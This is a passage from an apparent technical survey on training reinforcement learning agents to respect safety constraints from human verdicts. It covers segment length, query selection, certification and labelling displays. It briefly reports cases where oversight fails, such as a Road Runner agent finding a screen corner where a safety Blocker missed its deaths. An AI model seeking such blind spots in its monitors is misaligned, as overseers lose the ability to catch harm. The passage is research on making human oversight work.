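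The number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. When η is 0.9, a checkpoint every 66 steps keeps the effort of evaluating the hardest step to about 1,000 times that of the easiest, so a 1,000-step process needs 15 checkpoints. A 2,000-step process needs 28, even if the hardest step is allowed to take 2,000 times as much effort as the easiest.

One might instead run the process several times from the same intermediate point and see how often it ends well. Emadi shows that this helps little if the runs tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, any number of runs gives at most as much information as ten independent ones. If a person has to judge every run, they must also give many labels instead of one.

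Emadi explains that the exponential data requirement doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues because the coverage ratio C also grows exponentially with the length of the process in this setting. Jia and colleagues mention a similar limit for language models. When a model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each state contains everything written so far. Two different texts therefore never reach the same state, and covering single actions becomes as hard as covering whole sequences.

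| Source | What the label records | Cost of coarse labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*; Liu and colleagues | A thumbs up or down that depends randomly on the segment's total | Exponential in the largest possible total for a segment |
| The same two papers | The segment's total, with an error from each step | Almost none |
| Jia and colleagues | The trajectory's total | At most polynomial in H, with good coverage |
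| Ren and Xie | The trajectory's total, with a possibly large error | Up to H times as many trajectories |
| Ren and Xie | Whether every step succeeded | Up to about 2^H trajectories |
| Emadi | Whether the final state is good | Exponential in the distance from the step to the end |

The size of the totals matters as well as the type of label. Jia and colleagues assume that a trajectory's total lies between 0 and 1, however long it is. Thumbs-up verdicts would also work well with totals that small, because the totals would stay on the steep part of the sigmoid. When Jia and colleagues replace totals with comparisons between trajectories, their error bound gains a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and nearly 500 million when V is 10.

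### When one unsafe step decides the verdict

A person who watches a whole drive can see a violation at step 10 directly, unlike an inspector at the end of a production line. The evidence of that violation isn't lost as long as the person remembers it. But a later violation can mask it, because the drive would then be unsafe even without the earlier one.

Emadi's formula can describe this masking. Suppose a drive is either "still safe" or "already unsafe", and each step has a probability p of making a safe drive unsafe. Then η is at most 1 − p, so more dangerous agents need to be judged in shorter segments. With Δ² again at 0.1 and 1,000 verdicts, H_crit is at most about 460 steps if p is 1%, but only 13 if p is 30%.

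Laboratories solve a similar problem when they pool blood samples and test each pool for a disease. If the pools are too small, nearly all come back negative, and if they are too large, nearly all come back positive. In both cases the lab could have guessed most of the results. A test provides the most information when the two results are equally likely.

For a segment of k steps that are each unsafe with probability p, independently of one another, this happens when

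(1 − p)^k = 1/2, so k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

The best segment length is about 69 steps when p is 1% and two steps when p is 30%. When p is 1%, about 69 steps is also the longest segment at which RLSF would still label a typical safe step correctly, because both lengths fall where half the segments are safe. RLSF would therefore do better with somewhat shorter segments, while an algorithm that used the "any unsafe step" rule exactly could use segments of that length.

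Information theory measures the value of a verdict in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If each step has a 1% chance of being unsafe (p = 1%), a verdict on a single step gives only 0.08 bits on average, because it is almost always "safe". A verdict on 69 steps gives one bit, because "safe" and "unsafe" are about equally likely. By 1,000 steps the verdict is almost always "unsafe" and gives only 0.0007 bits.

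Nobody knows the fraction of unsafe steps in advance if the constraint is still unknown, but the verdicts show whether the segment length is about right. Segments could be longer if most are judged safe, and should be shorter if most are judged unsafe. As an agent improves from 30% unsafe steps to 1% and then 0.1%, the best length rises from 2 steps to 69 and then 693.

Violations usually come in runs, so segments can be longer at the same rate of unsafe steps. Suppose 1% of steps are unsafe, always in runs of seven like the one in the earlier 1,000-step drive. A run then starts about once every 700 steps, and segments can be about 480 steps long, rather than 69, before half of them contain a violation.

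Group testing also doesn't fit an evaluator who tolerates a certain number of unsafe steps, as in TraCeS. This evaluator would be sure about drives far from the limit and inconsistent about drives near it. The sigmoid, with x as the distance from the limit, is probably a better model of those judgments.

### Adding the time people take

The calculation so far counts verdicts and treats watching as free. With a fixed time a per clip and a time b per step, as before, judging N steps in clips of k steps takes

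N × (a/k + b)

As an illustration, take a = 3 seconds, b = 0.05 seconds and N = 100,000 steps, with each step unsafe 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| Steps per clip | Verdicts | Hours | Clips that are safe | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 84.7 | 99% | 8,080 bits |
| 50 | 2,000 | 3.1 | 61% | 1,940 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.004% | 0.07 bits |

Judging clips of 50 steps rather than single steps saves more than 81 hours and keeps about a quarter of the information. Lengthening the clips to 1,000 steps saves another hour and a half but loses practically all the information. Watching alone takes 1.4 hours at any clip length, so once clips are longer than a/b (60 steps here), watching takes up more than half the time and lengthening them further saves little.

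The most useful clip length is the one that yields the most information per second of human time. Because watching takes time, it is usually shorter than the length that yields the most per verdict:

| Unsafe steps | Best length per verdict | Best length per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | about 105 |
| 1% | 69 | about 35 |
| 10% | 7 | 6 |
| 30% | 2 | 2 |

The difference is largest when violations are rare. A 693-step clip takes nearly 38 seconds to judge and yields one bit of information, while a 105-step clip takes about eight seconds and yields nearly half a bit. These lengths depend on the made-up timings, and the best clips would be longer if understanding each scene took 30 seconds rather than three.

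The model assumes that people judge long clips as accurately as short ones, and that a short clip contains enough context to judge. Errors in judging long clips would favour shorter ones, and missing context would favour longer ones. The model also assumes that the algorithm can use every bit, which RLSF, for example, can't.

### Segments that are too short or too long

Missing context is central to *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), which presents an algorithm that trains a policy directly from comparisons between segments, without first learning a reward function. The paper assumes that people judge a segment partly by what they expect to happen next. In a task with a goal, for example, people prefer a robot that is approaching it to one that is moving away, even if both are equally far from it on average.

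This expectation can be wrong by up to some amount ν. Suppose an evaluator watches N steps per training update, in segments of L steps. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating the policy's value is then at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L·log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where γ is the discount factor. The part before the plus sign grows with L, because longer segments mean fewer of them and so a less reliable average. The part after it shrinks, because in a longer segment the evaluator sees more and has to guess less.

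For example, let γ be 0.99, δ be 0.05, N be 100,000 and ν be 20, on a scale where the best possible value is 100. The bound is then 20.2 for segments of 10 steps, 11.2 for 230 steps and 19.2 for 1,000 steps. With ten times as much viewing, the best segment length rises to about 370 steps, because the average is already reliable and the evaluator's guesses are the larger problem.

Assmus and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried segments of 5 to 40 steps and six amounts of viewing, from one-sixteenth to twice the usual amount, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best segment length rose steadily with the amount of viewing, as the bound predicts. But the evaluator was simulated, and it used the reward the robot actually went on to earn in that run as its expectation of the future. The test therefore supports the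 trade-off but doesn't show how badly real people guess future rewards.

In the main robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O at three segment lengths against three algorithms that compare whole trajectories. At the longest horizon, at least one of the three lengths beat all the other algorithms in each of three environments. This comparison somewhat favours SP3O, because only its best segment length had to win, but the advantage generally grew with the horizon.

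The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a language model to write less toxic text, using a program to judge toxicity. SP3O compared single sentences and the other algorithms compared whole passages. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the others took longer.

In the robot experiments, the evaluator saw as many steps for SP3O as for two of the three other algorithms, and fewer than for the third. Matching the steps is fair if only watching takes the evaluator's time, but not if answering does too. With 1,000-step episodes, each update of those two algorithms used 45 pairs of whole trajectories, or 90,000 steps. SP3O divided the same number of steps into 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. The simulated evaluator answered 50 times per pair, and training took 100 updates, so SP3O received about 11 million answers and each of those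 two algorithms received 225,000.

At a tenth of a second per step, watching the footage afresh for every answer would take people 12,500 hours, whether they judged 20-step segments or whole trajectories. At two seconds per answer, answering would add 6,250 hours for the segments and 125 hours for whole trajectories. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive feedback throughout training and suggest using rules or AI systems to provide it, or asking only about the pairs most likely to be informative.

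## Which trajectories should people be shown, and when can the questions stop?

Coarser verdicts save answering time, but somebody still has to watch every trajectory. Judging fewer trajectories saves both watching and answering time. This should be possible because an agent in training produces thousands of drives, and many resemble drives someone has already judged. Researchers call it active learning when an algorithm chooses which examples people label.

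### Why algorithms don't compute the best question

Ideally, the evaluator would see the drives whose verdicts would improve the final policy most. To find the value of one drive, the algorithm would have to assume the answer "safe", retrain the classifier and the policy, and measure the improvement. It would then do the same for "unsafe" and average the two results, weighted by how likely each answer is.

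The algorithm would also have to consider drives together, because judging two nearly identical drives is hardly more useful than judging one. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten drives from a hundred, and ten verdicts can come out in 1,024 ways. Chirra and colleagues call the calculation intractable, and Christiano and colleagues left it to future work. Practical methods use less computation to guess which verdicts will be useful.

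### Random choice, entropy and disagreement

The simplest method is to choose at random. This gives a representative sample of the agent's behaviour, but when violations are rare, most of the chosen drives will be routine.

Entropy sampling picks the drives about which the classifier is least certain. If the classifier gives a step probability p of being safe, the entropy of that step in bits is

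−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the classifier is certain. Chirra and colleagues tested a version that averages the entropy over all the steps in a drive, which can hide a brief danger. Suppose the classifier rates seven steps out of 1,000 at one half and the rest at 99%. That drive averages about 0.09 bits, while a drive with every step at 95% averages 0.29 bits, so the evaluator would see the second drive first.

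*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the averaging by asking only about the most uncertain pairs of state and action after each episode. People give fewer verdicts, but they may still have to watch the surrounding steps to understand the scene. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026) ranks trajectories by how much the entropy fluctuates from step to step, then asks about one step in each. In the example above, this would favour the drive with seven doubtful steps. With similar amounts of feedback, trajectories with larger fluctuations helped the agent more. But the task was following navigation instructions, and the entropy measured doubt about where to go, not about safety.

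Neural networks can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from their training data. One remedy is to train several networks on different samples of the same verdicts and ask people about the cases where the networks' predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues used three networks. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This method, which they call a crude approximation, worked worse in some tasks than choosing pairs at random. One plausible reason is that predictions differ most on strange clips, which a good policy would rarely produce.

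TraCeS uses a single network to estimate each step's cost and the spread of that estimate. Low and colleagues divide the standard deviation of a drive's total cost by its mean and pick the drives with the highest ratios. A drive with an estimated cost of 0.2 ± 0.2 therefore ranks above one with 5 ± 1.

With 1,000 trajectories chosen this way, TraCeS stayed within the cost budget of 25 on all 12 tasks. When Low and colleagues chose the trajectories at random, it exceeded the budget on two tasks. Its average costs on those were 31.1 for a hopping robot and 30.8 for a rolling ball, compared with 18.0 and 24.3 with selection. On the ten tasks where both methods stayed within the budget, selection earned more reward on eight, and each method had the lower cost on five. So selection probably helps on difficult tasks, but the hopping robot's cost varied so much between runs that its result could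 be chance.

### Counting the states that people have judged

RLSF doesn't rely on the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty. Chirra and colleagues reason that the classifier is most likely to be wrong in states it has never trained on, so RLSF asks about drives that go somewhere new. They call this novelty sampling. After each batch of drives, RLSF does the following:

1. It converts every state into a short code, so that similar states usually share a code.
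2. It looks up how often each code has appeared in drives that the evaluator has judged.
3. If at least e states in a drive have codes with a count of zero, it shows the drive to the evaluator.
4. It adds the codes from that drive to the count.

(The pseudocode in the paper prints the test in step 3 the wrong way round, with counts above zero.)

The codes come from a method called SimHash, which multiplies the state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Suppose a state consists of x, the car's distance to the right of the lane centre in metres, and y, its speed above the limit in metres per second. Suppose also that multiplying it by the random matrix gives x + y, x − 2y and y − 2x.

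| State | x | y | The three sums | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | −1 | −0.9, 2.1, −1.2 | − + − |
| Q | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8, 2.2, −1.4 | − + − |
| R | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1, −1.9, 0.8 | + − + |
| S | 1 | 10 | 11, −19, 8 | + − + |

Suppose e is 1 and the evaluator has judged only a drive that stayed in state P. RLSF would skip a drive that stayed in state Q, because Q has the same code as P. It would show the evaluator a drive that reached state R, where the car is slightly over the limit. After that, it would skip a drive that reached state S, even though the car there is a metre off centre and 10 metres per second too fast.

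SimHash gives R and S the same code because multiplying every number in a state by ten doesn't change any signs. Longer codes don't help here, though they do separate most real states, which contain many numbers that rarely all grow together. They also make more states count as new, so people have to judge more drives.

Novelty sampling needs no schedule, because the number of questions falls by itself. Every drive the evaluator judges adds at least one new code, and a code of n signs has only 2ⁿ possible values, so the questions must eventually stop. In practice they become rare much sooner, because the agent increasingly revisits familiar states.

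The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many trajectories people will have to label. When Low and colleagues ran RLSF on eight tasks, the average number of labelled trajectories ranged from about 3,200 to 15,200, and they found no simple way to cap it. A team with a fixed number of hours would have to stop the questions early or choose e and the code length by trial and error.

### Does asking about new states work better?

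Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random choice and entropy sampling. The other methods needed a fixed budget of questions, which they spread evenly over training or concentrated near the start. In one comparison, novelty sampling used about 1,950 questions and the other methods had 2,000. In another, on the Biased Pendulum task, it used about 3,600 and the others had 4,000.

Entropy sampling beat random choice, and asking more questions early beat spreading them evenly. Novelty sampling beat every combination of these. Each result is an average of only three runs. No other method used novelty sampling's timing, so the comparisons don't show whether it did better because it selected better drives or just because the questions came at better times. All the methods used roughly the same number of questions, so the results don't show how much human effort novelty sampling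 would save for equally good behaviour.

Another test supports the reasoning behind the method. After 250,000 training steps, Chirra and colleagues sorted the trajectories from the next 50,000 steps into new and familiar ones. The classifier predicted the evaluator's verdicts less accurately on the new trajectories.

### What familiar states can hide

The classifier may still mislabel familiar states. After a single "unsafe" verdict on a 1,000-step drive, RLSF counts every state in the drive as judged, so it may not show people later drives whose verdicts would reveal that most of those states are harmless.

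The count also ignores actions. An agent could do something dangerous for the first time in a state that the evaluator has seen many times, and RLSF would select that trajectory for evaluation only if the action led to enough new states. Chirra and colleagues tried counting state-action pairs instead, but this made performance worse.

These gaps can be tolerable when people judge recordings, because a missed drive is only a missed chance to learn. They are much more serious when the same method decides when a person should watch a live agent. Saunders and colleagues warn that such a method must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Their unsupervised agents caused ten thousand or more catastrophes in each game, so a method that missed only 1% of them would let at least a hundred happen.

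Checking for novelty might still have helped in Road Runner, where the agent found a corner of the screen in which it could die without the Blocker detecting it. Saunders and colleagues observed that this position looked different from the others, which is probably why the Blocker missed it. In environments where the agent can wait, they suggest blocking any action that seems to lead somewhere new until a person has judged it. This would still miss new dangers that look familiar.

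The agent's own caution can hide mistakes too, because once it learns to avoid a harmless region, the evaluator gets no new drives through it. When the classifier instead underestimates how unsafe a region is, the agent keeps visiting it and the evaluator has a chance to object. Chirra and colleagues found that RLSF became too cautious when they limited its memory to 100,000 steps of judged behaviour, or about two rounds of data collection. They attribute this partly to the agent avoiding harmless regions and partly to the classifier forgetting older verdicts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

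Keeping all the old verdicts reduces the forgetting, but it doesn't send the agent back to places it wrongly avoids. Novelty sampling may also leave underestimated costs uncorrected, because once a dangerous region's codes are familiar, the agent can visit it repeatedly without RLSF requesting new verdicts.

### Sending the agent to find doubtful cases

RLSF waits for the agent to come across something new. SABRE, the algorithm in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), instead trains the agent to look for states where a verdict would be useful. Each verdict is on whether a particular action is safe in a particular state. The agent must never take an unsafe action, even during training.

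SABRE starts with a set of possible safety rules and discards those that contradict a verdict. Suppose a cleaning robot can safely roll towards a staircase only if it is farther away than some unknown distance. The owner has judged from earlier recordings that rolling forward is safe at 50 cm and unsafe at 10 cm. Every limit between those distances is still possible, so the robot may roll forward only from 50 cm or more.

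Suppose the robot rolls forward from 50 cm and stops at 40 cm. After the episode, SABRE asks the owner whether rolling forward from there, which the robot has not yet tried, would be safe. If the answer is yes, the limit must lie between 10 and 40 cm, and if it is no, between 40 and 50 cm. Asking about 80 cm would be pointless, because every remaining rule classifies rolling forward from there as safe.

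In a house with many rooms, the robot first has to reach such places. SABRE gives it a temporary reward for visiting states in which the remaining rules disagree, and allows only actions that all these rules classify as safe. It runs the resulting policy, collects verdicts on the doubtful actions, and repeats. After several rounds, the verdicts make more actions available, so the robot can explore further. Finally, SABRE trains a policy for the real task using only actions known to be safe.

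Bennett and colleagues prove that the number of verdicts is at most roughly proportional to

A × H² × log(1/ε) × log(1/δ)

where A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best safe one, and δ is the permitted chance of failing to achieve this. The result also depends on how complicated the environment and the set of possible rules are. If those stay the same and an episode becomes ten times longer, the limit on verdicts grows about a hundredfold. The limit on episodes includes a term proportional to H⁴/ε, so it grows at least ten-thousandfold. SABRE therefore asks about a shrinking share of the agent's behaviour, but the total human effort can still grow faster than the length of an episode.

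The guarantee that training involves no unsafe actions depends on strong assumptions. The true safety rule must be among the possible rules, and the agent must always have a known safe way to behave, such as standing still. The evaluator must also make no mistakes, because one wrong verdict could eliminate the true rule. The limit on the number of verdicts depends on further conditions, including a learning algorithm that reliably finds near-optimal policies for any reward.

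Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with five steps per episode and four actions. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, it took no unsafe actions and earned about as much reward as a standard algorithm that ignored safety. It requested verdicts on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The possible rules were simple enough that SABRE could calculate exactly where they disagreed. With a large neural network, so many rules would fit the verdicts that they might disagree almost everywhere outside the judged examples.

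Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) does not assume a known safe policy for every state. It guarantees safety throughout each episode only with high probability, and assumes a particular statistical form for the safety rule. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies the idea of seeking out uncertainty to demonstrations, requesting new ones where they would best narrow down the constraint.

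### When can the questions stop?

Stopping the questions while the policy is still changing is risky. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. In their usual method, people answer questions throughout training, but at a rate that halves each time the length of training doubles. They therefore answer as many questions between one and two million steps as between two and four million.

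In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025), a robot asks for feedback only when its learning stalls or gets worse. It learned to pick up a cube in simulation almost every time, with about half as much feedback as a robot that always asked. This rule could be dangerous for learning safety constraints, because a car's progress may keep improving while it drives more recklessly. The algorithm would need to measure progress in safety, which is difficult when the cost function is unknown.

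A lack of new or doubtful drives is a sign that the classifier has little left to learn, but it isn't evidence that the agent is safe. To get that evidence, people need to judge a random sample of the agent's drives. Among drives chosen for novelty or doubt, the unsafe share could be much higher or lower than it is among all the agent's drives.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, check a set of recordings for safety before a policy imitates them. A model first learns from comparisons of short clips to score whole recordings for safety, and selects those with the best scores. The evaluator then judges 200 recordings drawn at random from the full collection. These judgments are meant to certify that at most 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of certifying a worse selection.

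If the selection contains the top 15% of recordings, about 30 of the 200 random labels will fall inside it. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe recordings among those 30 would be 9.8%. The selection can therefore be certified if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. With 400 labels, about 60 would fall inside the selection, and it could be certified with up to ten unsafe recordings among them.

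The procedure issued a certificate on four of 15 simulated tasks and refused on the rest. A refusal can also be a reason to stop asking for labels. If more than a quarter of the recordings are unsafe in every selection the procedure considers, the chance of a certificate stays at 10% or less however many labels people provide. Collecting safer recordings or improving the scores would then help more than further labelling. Haroon and Fleming show how to estimate the chance of a certificate from the labels already collected, which could help people decide whether to provide more.

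A classifier trained on only 50 to 400 of the random labels, with no comparisons, picked recordings good enough to produce safe policies on 11 to 13 of the 15 tasks, compared with 12 for the full procedure. The evaluator was again a script. If each recording had 1,000 steps, a person would need about five and a half hours to watch 200 of them, at the tenth of a second per step assumed earlier. This is far less than RLSF or TraCeS would need, but it relies on a collection that already contains enough safe behaviour.

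A certificate for the recordings doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, yet the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20, so a person still has to judge the trained agent. If n randomly chosen drives are all safe, we can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe drives is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1% of drives are unsafe, a person would have to watch 300 drives without finding a violation, which takes more than eight hours at 100 seconds each. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are unsafe would take 3,000 drives and 83 hours, and any further training would require a new sample.

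## Can a better display or a different kind of answer make judging cheaper?

Even if an algorithm chooses the training examples well, somebody has to watch 83 hours of clean driving to show that fewer than one drive in a thousand is unsafe. Researchers have tried to make each judgement faster with better displays, which would shorten this check. They have also tried to reduce the number of judgements needed for training by asking for answers that give more information than "safe" or "unsafe".

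### Pointing out what to look at

People who compare robot videos on a plain screen can get bored and miss things. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moves a can from a table to a bin. One participant overlooked a minor collision between the can and the table, and another called the work "incredibly tedious".

The researchers then built a display that uses the simulator's data to measure things such as collisions, the can's distance from the table edge and the length of the arm's path. Buttons under each video let people replay key moments, such as a collision, and charts show where a video is most unusual. The system starts with pairs that clearly differ, and it regularly repeats an old pair. It praises people who give the same answer as before and suggests a break to those who don't.

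Lyu and colleagues tested this display with 21 people and a plain one with another 21. Each person judged 115 pairs, ten of them repeats. Sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes, but only about a quarter of that was labelling. The rest included instructions, loading time, a questionnaire and an interview.

| | Plain display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
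| Time per pair | 11.7 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The display made people more consistent and less bored, but also 39% slower. The difference in mental demand was not statistically significant.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra time and the extra consistency about cancel out. If there are only two possible answers and people contradict themselves only because of random slips, the repeats imply that people slipped on about 12% of pairs with the plain display and 6% with FARPLS. At those error rates, an answer provides at most 0.47 bits with the plain display and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, which is 44% more information for 39% more time. The better display would still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does lasting harm, as in SABRE, where one wrong verdict can eliminate the true safety rule.

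Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, and people in both groups were about equally likely to think they had overlooked details. Buttons that jump to key moments might save much more time in a long drive, but the experiment didn't test long videos; its clips lasted eight seconds at most.

When the constraint is unknown, a display is more useful if it shows factors that affect danger, such as speed and distance, and the person decides which combinations are unacceptable. A programmer who could make the display highlight every dangerous moment could turn the same program into a cost function, and would not need the person's judgments.

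More recent studies suggest that displays can save time when people are looking for particular facts. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about the records of AI agents, such as what an agent had produced and how it had spent its time. They answered all five types of question faster on average than with an existing dashboard, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that arranges an agent's decisions as a branching tree. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with the tree and another with a standard chat window and file viewer, and reported a substantially lower workload with the tree. Other tools have a model label the record before a person reads it. The participants in *AgentGUI* and *Atlas* were not asked to decide whether the agent had behaved safely. That may take longer than finding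 a fact, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance what to look for.

### Judging many behaviours at once

A person could also save time by giving one answer for a group of similar behaviours. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called CLRVis, which displays 2,000 states of a simulated robot as dots on a map, with similar states close together. The person hovers over dots to see pictures of the robot, draws loops around groups that look about equally good, and ranks the groups.

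The algorithm then counts every state in a better group as better than every state in a worse one. Five groups of 20 states make ten pairs of groups with 400 comparisons each, so a single ranking produces 4,000 comparisons. Many of these are nearly redundant, and some are wrong because the groups are never perfectly uniform.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLRVis with a pairwise method, which asks about two states at a time. They measured how much human time each needed to reach the pairwise method's best performance. For a robot arm, CLRVis needed 1,330 seconds and the pairwise method needed 3,345, a speedup of about 2.5 times. For a robot that had to stand on its head, the times were 1,800 and 12,489 seconds, a speedup of about 7 times.

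Both speedups come from experiments with simulated people. The researchers timed a real person on a few rounds of ranking to estimate how long CLRVis takes, and assumed three seconds per answer for the pairwise method. However, they gave the pairwise method an advantage by assuming its answers contained no mistakes. Real people used CLRVis only for the arm and a swimming robot, where they did about as well as the simulated people or better. No real person tried it on the task with the sevenfold speedup, because that would have taken too much human time.

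CLRVis also shows only still pictures. A picture can show that a car is too close to the one in front, but not that it has just cut in.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to video clips and tested it on ten people with experience of reinforcement learning. Each spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 21 minutes comparing groups. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and the error rate was 10.8% for groups and 12.8% for pairs.

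The 86.7% overstates the gain, because one verdict on two groups counts as several preferences. When Kompatscher and colleagues turned each verdict into every possible pair, as CLRVis does, the trained robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The researchers therefore kept only as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group. In simulations with the same number of preferences for each method, comparing groups gave worse results than comparing single pairs when an algorithm chose the groups. Comparing groups did slightly better than comparing pairs when the simulated person chose the groups, though that difference could be chance.

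Robots trained on the ten people's group comparisons earned 61% more reward on average, but the difference was not statistically significant either. Participants also found the group display harder to use. One of the most successful participants said it allowed more comparisons at once but took more mental effort.

Group verdicts seem riskier for judging safety than for comparing preferences. If 19 drives in a group are safe and the twentieth contains a half-second violation, the group still looks much better than a group of reckless drives, so a preference between them is mostly right. But a "safe" verdict on the group would mislabel the unsafe drive. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to watch every drive, so a group verdict would only save time on answering.

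### Watching only selected clips

*PREFAB*, the method for labelling one's own emotions, reduces the amount people label within a single recording. In its user study, 25 people played a two-minute shooting game three times and labelled how their excitement had risen and fallen. They labelled one session in full. For the other two, a neural network predicted where their excitement had changed direction, and they labelled only clips around those moments, with a preview of each clip in one session and without previews in the other. The software filled in the gaps by extending the trend from the end of each clip.

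Selecting clips reduced the workload only when people saw previews. With previews, people were also more confident in their answers than with full labelling. Sixteen people preferred clips with previews, seven preferred full labelling, and two preferred clips without previews.

Watching each clip twice saves time only when the clips cover less than half of the recording. They covered 68% on average, so previewing and labelling them took 36% longer than the recording itself. They covered less than half in only 3 of 50 sessions. In a larger collection of recordings from nine games, this happened in 12% to 25% of sessions, depending on the game. Only one of the 25 participants complained about the extra time, so labelling can feel easier even when it takes longer.

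The same calculation applies to safety, where the time saved could be greater. If software could narrow the possible violations down to 5% of a drive, watching those clips twice would take a tenth as long as watching the whole drive once.

Filling in the gaps between rated clips doesn't work for safety judgments. Excitement usually changes gradually enough for a straight line to be a reasonable guess, but a car can run a red light between two safe clips. PREFAB's participants had also just played the game themselves, so a safety evaluator who has never seen the drive would probably need more context.

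### Marking the first unsafe step

A more informative answer can save effort without any change to the display. In the earlier drive of 1,000 steps, the car follows another vehicle too closely from step 412 to step 418. If the evaluator only calls the drive "unsafe", that answer doesn't show whether any particular step was safe. If the evaluator instead says that the first unsafe step was 412, the algorithm can label steps 1 to 411 as safe and step 412 as unsafe.

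The table assumes, as before, that watching a step takes a tenth of a second and answering takes two seconds. It also assumes that rewinding to find the exact step takes five seconds, a made-up figure, and that an evaluator who needs only the first violation stops watching after finding it.

| Answer | Known safe | Known unsafe | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 43 seconds |
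| "The first unsafe step is 412" | 411 | 1 | 588 | 48 seconds |
| A verdict on each of ten segments | 900 | 0 | 100 | 2 minutes |
| A verdict on every step | 993 | 7 | 0 | 35 minutes |

The evaluator labels 412 steps with five more seconds of work. Someone who could only answer yes or no would need about ten questions to narrow 1,000 steps down to one.

The answer also avoids the problem that made Chirra and colleagues copy verdicts to every step. If pₜ is the classifier's estimate that step t is safe, the probability that the first unsafe step is number 412 is

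p₁ × p₂ × … × p₄₁₁ × (1 − p₄₁₂)

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term for each step, so the classifier can train on 412 ordinary labels without a surrogate loss. No safe step gets the label "unsafe". In the example where a car leaves a parking space and later runs a red light, leaving the space would get the label "safe" in every drive.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used this kind of answer on a large scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A language model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and people labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. Lightman and colleagues reason that this takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, because a person who can't just check the final answer has to look for a mistake anyway. Both kinds of answer give the same information about a correct solution, but when there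 is a mistake, marking it also gives its location.

Lightman and colleagues used the resulting dataset, about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, to train a model that picks the best of many solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions it picked were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which a large model supplied the labels instead of people. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, as expected from the theory of step and outcome feedback.

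The figure of 800,000 labels understates the human effort because it excludes labels used for quality control and those from tasks that people couldn't complete. People produced nearly 1.1 million in all. An early version of the task offered several alternatives for every step, and people spent a lot of time supervising long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers addressed this partly by ending the task at the first mistake.

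Unlike these labellers, someone judging a drive doesn't know whether there is a mistake to find. The labellers saw the correct final answer, and about 87% of the solutions in the main phase reached a wrong one, so they usually knew that a solution contained a mistake. As the agent improves, most drives will contain nothing to mark, and the answer for those will just be "safe".

Early violations can also hide later ones. If a car always clips the kerb as it pulls out and then runs a red light a minute later, the evaluator will mark the first violation and stop before reaching the second. The algorithm would learn about red lights only once the car had stopped clipping kerbs. An evaluator could continue past the first violation, but would then save less time.

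### Stopping the agent before something happens

An evaluator who watches live can press a stop button when danger appears, which ends the episode and saves watching the rest. But people often stop an agent because of what they expect it to do next, so the moment of the stop isn't necessarily the first unsafe step. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop in state s as

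P(stop) = 1 − exp( −α × E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

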